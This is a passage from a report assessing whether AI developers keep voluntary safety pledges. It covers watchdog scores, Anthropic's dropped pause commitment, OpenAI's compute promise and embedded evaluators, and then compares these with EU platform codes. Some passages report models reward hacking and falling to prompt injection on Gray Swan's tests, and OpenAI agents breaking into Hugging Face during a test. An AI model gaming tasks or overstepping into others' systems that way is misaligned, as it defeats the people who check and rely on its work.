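| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
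| All three | 6 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only six of the twenty signatories had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even this count is generous, because METR noted whether a framework contains a halting condition but not how easily a company could avoid triggering it.

Other trackers graded the contents of the frameworks. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for companies to develop AI responsibly, announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. These included Meta and xAI, even though both had published frameworks. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

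The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts was nearly as critical in July 2026. For their safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F. Z.ai had no framework but avoided an F because the panel also considered the Chinese rules it works under. The institute objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to the decision to deploy.

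The panel also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. The four companies are among the six whose frameworks had all three elements in METR's count, so the promise to stop has become weaker at most of the companies that had set it out in full. Counting published frameworks would not reveal these changes, because all four companies still have one.

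### Do scores improve when someone keeps scoring?

If companies care about being watched, those that get a poor public score should try to do better in the next edition. Two groups have scored AI developers repeatedly. Neither scores compliance with a particular pledge, but both cover the transparency and safety work that companies promised.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer out of 100 on what it discloses about its most important model, including training data, computing power, risks and use. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other products can run. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions.

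| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | A new set of 100 |
| Source of evidence | Researchers' search of public material | Reports the companies submitted | Companies' reports; researchers' search for six companies |

The 21-point rise in the average score in 2024 is the best evidence in any of these assessments that scrutiny can change what companies do. The questions stayed the same, and every company that appeared in both editions published something new. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise.

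Some of the new disclosures were easy to make, such as a statement that the company had not used human labour to create training data. Others were more substantial, and several developers revealed for the first time how much computing power had gone into their models. The researchers had also started asking companies for information directly, and engaged with many of them for months. This may have led to more disclosure than the fear of a low score did.

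*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average had dropped almost to its 2023 level, erasing most of the earlier gains. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. The researchers had rewritten the questions, adding several on how companies acquire data and how people use their models, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gave Brazilian readers the same warning.

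Harder questions can't explain all of the decline, because some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still ranked among the top three. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports for the 2024 edition, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the evidence on both companies themselves.

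Reputational pressure alone doesn't explain the differences between companies well either. Of the six developers in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025, though journalists cover them far more than AI21, whose score rose from 25 to 66. The three leaders in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers can refuse to buy without the right documents, so these companies may be responding to their buyers rather than to the index.

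Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, an index can keep big developers from performing conspicuously badly, but it will not push them to do much more than their rivals. The evidence is thin, since DeepSeek and Alibaba also finished in the middle.

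The index's second edition came out seven months after the first, and the third came out nineteen months after the second. In October 2026, Exame still described the 2025 edition as the latest. If a company stopped disclosing something in the summer of 2024, more than a year could therefore pass before the index showed the change.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute says it wants its index to create reputational pressure. Its reviewers read evidence on each company, including public documents and answers to a questionnaire, and give letter grades in six areas. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averages their grades. The table uses the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a D is 1.0.

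| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
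| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The late 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article that a user quoted on a developers' forum in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The July 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the rest come from the two-page summary of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

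The seven companies in both editions averaged 1.40 in July 2025 and 1.47 a year later. Six of them improved, by 0.18 on average, and xAI fell by 0.58. The average across all companies fell from 1.40 to 1.27 because the institute had added Alibaba and Mistral, which both scored badly.

An improvement of 0.18 is small, about half the distance between a C and a C+. It could come from better safety work or a slightly more lenient panel, since some reviewers and questions changed between editions. Letter grades also make small changes look larger. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C, but 2.30 would have been a C+. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, which is hard to explain by anything the company did.

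Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire for the 2026 edition. The four that did not, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, finished in the bottom four places. Not answering may have lowered their scores, or they may not have answered because they had little to report. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that hardly any company had wanted to take part at first and that the index was already affecting internal discussions. The increase in answers does suggest that more companies care about their reputations. His claim about internal discussions is harder to assess, because he has a strong incentive to believe that his project works and outsiders can't observe those discussions.

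Interviews can help answer this question. Kogen, cited by Wang and colleagues, studied an older index that scores technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. She interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This suggests that scores work partly by giving other people information they can use, so an index may have very little effect if campaigners don't use it.

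The strictness of the grades is open to dispute. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. These objections cast more doubt on the level of a grade than on changes in it, because a panel that stays equally strict can still detect improvement.

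The two indexes can also move in opposite directions for the same company. Meta's transparency score fell 29 points between May 2024 and December 2025, while its safety grade rose from F to D. Meta published a safety framework in that time, which the institute's reviewers reward, and the transparency index has far more questions about training data and use.

### Good documents and badly behaved models

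All of these scores depend heavily on documents, and a company can write a good framework and then ignore it. Testing the models themselves provides a partial check. The start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker that runs models through 17 tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

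A model from the company in third place on the AI Safety Index did worse on this test than one from the company in seventh. Google's other models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against the newer Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded against Nvidia's open model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time, although Nvidia has signed the White House and Seoul commitments and published a framework.

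These results don't prove that any company broke a pledge, because no pledge sets a limit on reward hacking or prompt injection. They show that a single grade for a company's paperwork may not reflect large differences between its products. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it has also developed new tests with Nvidia.

### No group to compare with

Even a perfect record of what companies did would not show that the pledges caused it. In an invented example, signatories' scores rise from 40 to 55 after they sign, while those of similar companies that never signed rise from 40 to 52. Most of the improvement would then have happened anyway, and the pledge would account for at most three of the 15 points. A researcher who looked only at signatories would attribute all 15 to the pledge.

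No assessment of AI pledges has a proper comparison group. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. Both indexes include some companies that did not sign particular pledges, but neither index began before the pledges did. The Transparency Index first appeared in October 2023, three months after the first companies signed at the White House. The indexes also can't provide a group of unmonitored companies, because scoring a company is a form of monitoring.

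The available comparisons are suggestive at best. Of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index, all but Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the Seoul commitments. For safety frameworks, Alibaba got the same D- as Z.ai, and DeepSeek got the same F as Mistral. Z.ai and Mistral are both signatories, so signing made no visible difference among the lowest-rated companies. But Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed the Chinese industry's own safety commitments, and the reviewers attributed much of the Chinese companies' ratings to Chinese regulation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Seoul commitments.

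Signatories of the EU code score slightly higher on the Transparency Index than other companies. But companies choose whether to sign, and one that already publishes a lot gives up less by promising to publish. Openness may therefore lead companies to sign, rather than signing making them more open.

New laws have made it harder to tell whether companies are keeping their pledges or just meeting legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Future of Life Institute noticed that companies updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached. A framework published in February 2025 is fair evidence that a company took its Seoul promise seriously, but one published in 2026 may only show that the company is complying with the law.

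Researchers could improve on existing studies by comparing signatories with companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues published their search scripts, sources and scores, so others could apply the same 30 questions to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, none of which signed in 2023. Archived web pages would show what signatories and non-signatories had disclosed before July 2023. To test the effect of public scoring, an index could list 40 smaller developers, publish scores for a random 20 this year and score all 40 next year. If the first 20 did no better than the others, publishing their scores would have made little difference, at least for companies of that size.

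## What happened when a company was seen to miss or drop a pledge?

Average scores can't show why a particular company changed its behaviour. Tracing a single promise from when a company made it to how the company responded to complaints can help explain the change. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each faced such complaints since 2024. Google published its missing document within weeks, while OpenAI never supplied the computing power its staff said it owed them.

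### Google's missing model card

Under the White House commitments of 2023, Google promised a safety report for every significant new public release. In Seoul in 2024 it also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models.

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for free. It advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks but published nothing about safety tests. Model cards are public, so reporters could see that this one was missing. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had published no card because the release was "experimental". On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit.

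Google's explanation relied on the fact that the White House text never defined a "significant" release. The defence was still weak, because Google called the model its most capable and offered it to everyone.

Google published a short model card in mid-April and a longer one at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, whose supporters had asked their MPs to sign. Fortune (2025) reported that the signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also complained that the first card lacked substantive detail on outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to say whether the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had taken part.

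Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5, but Google had not given the institute access before the release. That did not clearly break the Seoul promise, under which companies agreed to describe any outside involvement but not necessarily to arrange it. Google's months of silence about outside involvement are harder to reconcile with the promise.

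Press attention probably sped up the first card. Google had told TechCrunch that it would publish one when the model became generally available, which happened in June, and the card came out about two months before that. The parliamentarians' letter had less visible effect. They had asked for a timetable for future safety reports, and Google gave none in its replies to the two magazines. Google did publish a card on the day it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, but by then California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish such reports, so the letter may have had little to do with it.

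### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided up its chips, so the lapse came to light only because insiders left or talked to reporters. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved their team and would fold its work into other research. Days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, even though its total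 computing budget never came close to the promised 20%.

The promise was so vague that even this was hard to judge. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. As an invented example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 400 a year later, the team would get 20 units a year under the first reading and five under the second. By the second year, five units would be only 1.25% of the company's total.

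According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That share could just about satisfy the least generous reading of the pledge. But if OpenAI was following a plan to provide 5% a year, it apparently never told the people asking for the chips.

When US senators questioned OpenAI that summer, it reinterpreted the promise. It said it had committed the computing power to AI safety, and denied promising it to the Superalignment team in particular. It did not re-form the team. When the New Yorker asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

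The strongest reaction to the lapse came from employees. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures over the following months, including co-founder John Schulman, though people also leave for other reasons. Losing researchers hurts a company that competes for them, but it also removes the people most likely to press it from inside to keep its promise.

Internal conflict may explain the outcome better than any calculation about reputation. Sutskever had been on the board that briefly dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and largely disappeared from view after Altman returned. The team therefore lost its most senior advocate before the public knew anything was wrong.

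In the same month as the resignations, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clauses that Vox had exposed. Reporters and employees were watching both matters, and both embarrassed the company. But OpenAI could drop the clauses while giving up almost nothing, whereas it needed its chips to train models and serve paying customers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research institute GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

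Anthropic dropped a smaller promise first. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, but its policy lacked the promised detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document but had not highlighted it in its main list of revisions, so readers had to compare versions to find out that the promise was gone. Anthropic did not restore it after the article.

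Anthropic announced the larger change itself on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contained the commitment to halt development if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.

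Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

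Anthropic's other reason was competition. It wrote that the world could become "less safe" if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, as quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Critics objected that this removed the core of the policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the old pledge as a promise that Anthropic would stop building its tools if they outstripped its ability to control them. Anthropic is right that pausing alone might only hand the lead to a less careful rival, but it already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise without making it depend on what they did. A pause was always going to be hardest when competition was fierce, and the promise was valuable because it reassured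 people about that situation.

The difficulty of measuring risk is a better argument against fixed thresholds than against caution. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has as much reason to slow down as one that knows it is. Anthropic says it acted cautiously at ASL-3 by putting the safeguards in place while still uncertain about the risk. It credits the policy with pushing it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and describes the burden as reasonable. If that is accurate, the pledge affected its conduct while compliance was manageable, and Anthropic dropped the part that might one day have become ruinous.

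#### Reports in place of a pause

Anthropic did not bring the pledge back after the criticism. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, issue a risk report every three to six months, and let outsiders review those reports in certain circumstances.

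Anthropic had thus replaced a promise about its actions with promises to disclose information. The outside reviews have since produced information that the company might not have volunteered. In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

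The same day, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

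Readers could check only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say so and listed what it could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason for the redactions, but they also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

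### Evaluators with "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised that its evaluators would also have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's public offer put pressure on OpenAI to make a stronger promise.

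Neither company's offer came with agreed rules. On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models, and that the two firms each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic would pay Accenture even though Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

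In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A few days later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced much looser terms for METR. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites a source who said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. The earlier report may have helped, but the talks could already have been moving toward looser terms. METR had also published its proposed conditions the day before the announcement, which would have made a restrictive agreement look bad.

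OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which are the most fully described of OpenAI's four arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
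| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as with a colleague | Approved staff; for others, Apollo must first involve OpenAI |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information it cannot share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
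| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what staff say | No special condition announced | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised and was in place 33 days after his announcement. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Its other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the programme as carrying out both Amodei's commitment and the White House Accord.

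OpenAI took 65 days and offered less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce has six weeks on site, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, which is closer to consulting than to monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the quotation comes from OpenAI's own footnote.

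Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI tied it to the White House Accord, which asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, and left out Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work existed and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also presents the programme as a beginning. Altman gave no date, so OpenAI has not missed a deadline, but it has clearly not delivered employee-like access.

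Several things besides a rival's example were pushing OpenAI towards outside assessment. It had signed the Accord, it was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, and California sued it over such incidents around the time of the announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These pressures explain why OpenAI invited assessors, but they are a weaker explanation for Altman's promise of employee-like access, which neither the Accord nor the break-in required.

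### What made companies respond?

The table compares the promises by what they would have cost to keep, how clear they were and who noticed the problem. The cost estimates are rough because no company has published figures.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Clarity | Who noticed a problem | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low | Fairly clear, but no deadline | Reporters, campaigners, parliamentarians | Published a report within weeks; admitted no breach |
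| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | Very high | Unclear | Its own staff, then reporters | Reinterpreted the promise |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 in time | Moderate | Clear | A journalist comparing versions | Pointed to a later version |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Possibly enormous | Clear action, uncertain trigger | Everyone, since Anthropic announced the change | Kept the change; promised reports and reviews |
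| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Moderate | Vague, no date | Reporters, the evaluators | Gave METR wide access |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | Moderate | Vague, no date | Reporters, safety researchers | Began four narrower pilots |

The burden of compliance explains the pattern best. Google only had to write up tests that it said it had run, while OpenAI would have had to take chips away from its products. This fits the condition for keeping a pledge, under which even certain exposure won't make a company comply if it expects to lose more by complying than by being exposed. But a light burden is not enough by itself. A safety framework also takes fairly little work to write, yet several signatories of the Seoul commitments still had none long after METR had listed the companies without one.

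A clear promise made it harder for a company to explain away a lapse. When challenged, the companies mostly disputed what they had promised, and none had to deny the facts. Google said the release was experimental, OpenAI said the chips were for safety in general, and Anthropic said the old text was outdated. Google's defence was the weakest because anyone could see that the model was public and had no model card.

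Unlike reporters, the evaluators could refuse to take part. A company that wants METR's name on its assessment has to offer terms that METR will accept. METR had also published its preferred terms, so readers could compare them with what OpenAI offered. Evaluators have this bargaining power only if they can afford to refuse, and a firm that gets much of its income from a developer may not be able to.

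These explanations are tentative. Six promises from three companies are too few to separate the effect of cost cleanly from that of visibility, and several pressures often arrived at once. Case histories still help trace the order of events. For example, the gap between the planned and actual dates of Google's card is better evidence of the effect of publicity than the card's existence is.

### Breaches that nobody noticed

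These cases cannot be used to estimate how often companies correct broken pledges, because they include only lapses that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. As a hypothetical example, if companies broke 100 pledges, outsiders noticed 20 and the companies corrected 10 of those, the known cases would suggest a correction rate of half, when the true rate was a tenth.

The breaches that get noticed are also unlikely to be typical. A missing public document is easy to spot and often easy to supply, while diverted computing power or weak protection of model weights is hard to see from outside and hard to fix. Known cases therefore probably make companies look more responsive than they are. OpenAI's handling of its computing pledge came to light only because insiders were willing to talk.

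Reported cases can also understate the effect of reputational pressure. If fear of exposure kept companies from breaking another 300 promises, no reporter would have written about those. Reputational pressure could then be working well even if every company that got caught refused to change.

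## Did pledges with regular reporting work in other industries?

In older industries, where some voluntary schemes with regular reports have run for decades, researchers have compared companies that signed up with similar companies that did not. Nobody has yet done a proper comparison of this kind for AI pledges. Online platforms offer the closest parallel to AI, partly because Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed pledges in both fields.

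### The EU's disinformation code

In 2018 the European Commission launched a Code of Practice on Disinformation, which platforms and advertising associations signed voluntarily. Reviewers soon complained that it was vague, had no measurable objectives and assigned nobody to check platforms' claims. A stronger version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments broken down into 128 measures. The largest platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, now report every six months using a shared template that requires figures as well as descriptions. A permanent task force brings together the signatories, the Commission, media regulators and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers.

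Few AI pledges have such a thorough reporting scheme. Yet *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) found large gaps in the 859 pages of first reports that five companies published in early 2023. For each measure, two readers recorded whether anything was missing and graded the answer from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

| Company | Measures with incomplete descriptions | Measures with incomplete figures | Average grade |
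|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The common template made weak answers easy to spot. Platforms had to describe how they helped users to think critically about what they read, but Meta described an Instagram campaign on privacy settings and screen time. The template also listed 12 manipulative tactics, such as creating fake accounts. Microsoft gave figures for four of them and said it could not compute the rest, although other companies had computed some of them. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms. The two companies may have counted differently, but without a shared question readers would have had no figure to compare with TikTok's.

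Mündges and Park graded whether the answers were complete but did not check whether they were true. They covered only the first reports, which companies wrote on an unfamiliar form. Park works for EDMO, which helps monitor the code, so she may be inclined to think the code needs more monitoring.

The task force has been harder to assess. Some commitments consist of working with it, and platforms reported that they did. Mündges and Park point out that outsiders can't judge how seriously the platforms took part without seeing the minutes. The signatories had also promised indicators within nine months of whether the code was reducing disinformation, but the working group produced no workable proposal in time. The signatories chose a company, TrustLab, which ran a pilot in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, according to the European Commission. The pilot measured how much disinformation came up in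 keyword searches, although people mostly find posts through personalised feeds. Five years after the code began, nobody could say whether it had reduced disinformation.

Twitter left many sections of its report blank and apparently copied others from its website. The report exposed the company's lack of effort, but the embarrassment did not make it improve, and it could escape further embarrassment by leaving the code. It did so months later, in May 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk. The company was still subject to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's binding law on online platforms. That December the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, by then called X, partly over its measures against information manipulation.

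Two years later, EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) assessed seven large services run by the remaining signatories. It still found a "clear gap" between the platforms' commitments and verifiable evidence that they had carried them out, and warned that the code "risks remaining performative", as Euronews (2025) reported. To judge whether the platforms' measures worked, EDMO relied on the opinions of researchers, fact-checkers and civil society groups, some of whom want data or money from the platforms. It also used a different grading scale from Mündges and Park, so comparing the two assessments can't show whether the reports had improved.

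On 1 July 2025, at the signatories' request, the code became a code of conduct under the DSA. Joining is still voluntary, but the European Commission calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" of whether the largest platforms comply with the law. The first reports under the new arrangement cover July to December 2025, according to CADE's *Platforms publish first disinformation reports under DSA-aligned code*, so it is too early to say whether legal backing has produced better answers.

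### Hate speech: a test the platforms did not write

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a code against illegal hate speech. They promised to review most notices about such posts within 24 hours and to remove the posts that were illegal. Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and others joined later.

The Commission relied on organisations across the EU rather than on the companies' own accounts. These organisations sent the platforms notices about posts they considered illegal and recorded what happened. They used a common method so that results could be compared between rounds (Pingen, 2021, *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*). In the seventh round, 36 organisations from 21 countries took part (European Commission, *Countering illegal hate speech online*).

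| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| Early 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 63.6% |

Removals rose from 28% to 70% in little more than a year, a much bigger change than any in AI companies' scores. The test probably helped, because it covered a precise promise and produced a figure for each company. But the Commission had no similar platforms outside the code to compare with, and other pressures were growing. In 2017 Germany passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with plainly illegal posts. Companies that hired moderators to comply with it would also have done better in the Commission's test.

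Platforms may also have tried harder during the official test rounds. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020) noted that comparable evaluations at other times had found "divergences in performance", but did not say whether platforms had done worse in them.

The later decline is harder to explain. New members didn't cause the fall in 2021, according to the figures in the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021). TikTok joined the test with a removal rate of 80.1%, while Instagram improved from 42% to 66.2% and Twitter from 35.9% to 49.8%. For the average to fall, other platforms must have removed a smaller percentage of reported content than before or received a larger share of the notices. A year later, the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) reported that only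 TikTok had become faster at reviewing notices. The Commission was still testing companies and publishing the results, so monitoring alone did not keep performance up. One possible reason is that the EU was adopting the DSA by 2022, and companies could no longer hope to avoid a law by doing well in the test.

The removal rate is also a flawed measure of good conduct, because a platform that deleted every post anyone complained about would score 100%, even if many of the posts were legal. The Commission has since brought a revised code under the DSA and published the first results under it, which combine the outside test with the companies' own data. Most platforms reviewed the majority of notices within 24 hours but disputed a significant share of the cases, according to Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code*.

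### Australia delists X

DIGI, a trade group that depends on contributions from social media companies, wrote and runs Australia's code on disinformation and misinformation. Signatories publish annual transparency reports. In the 2023 reports, Twitter was the only large company that left out how much Australian content it had removed, according to *Twitter withholding Australian disinformation data* (How, 2023).

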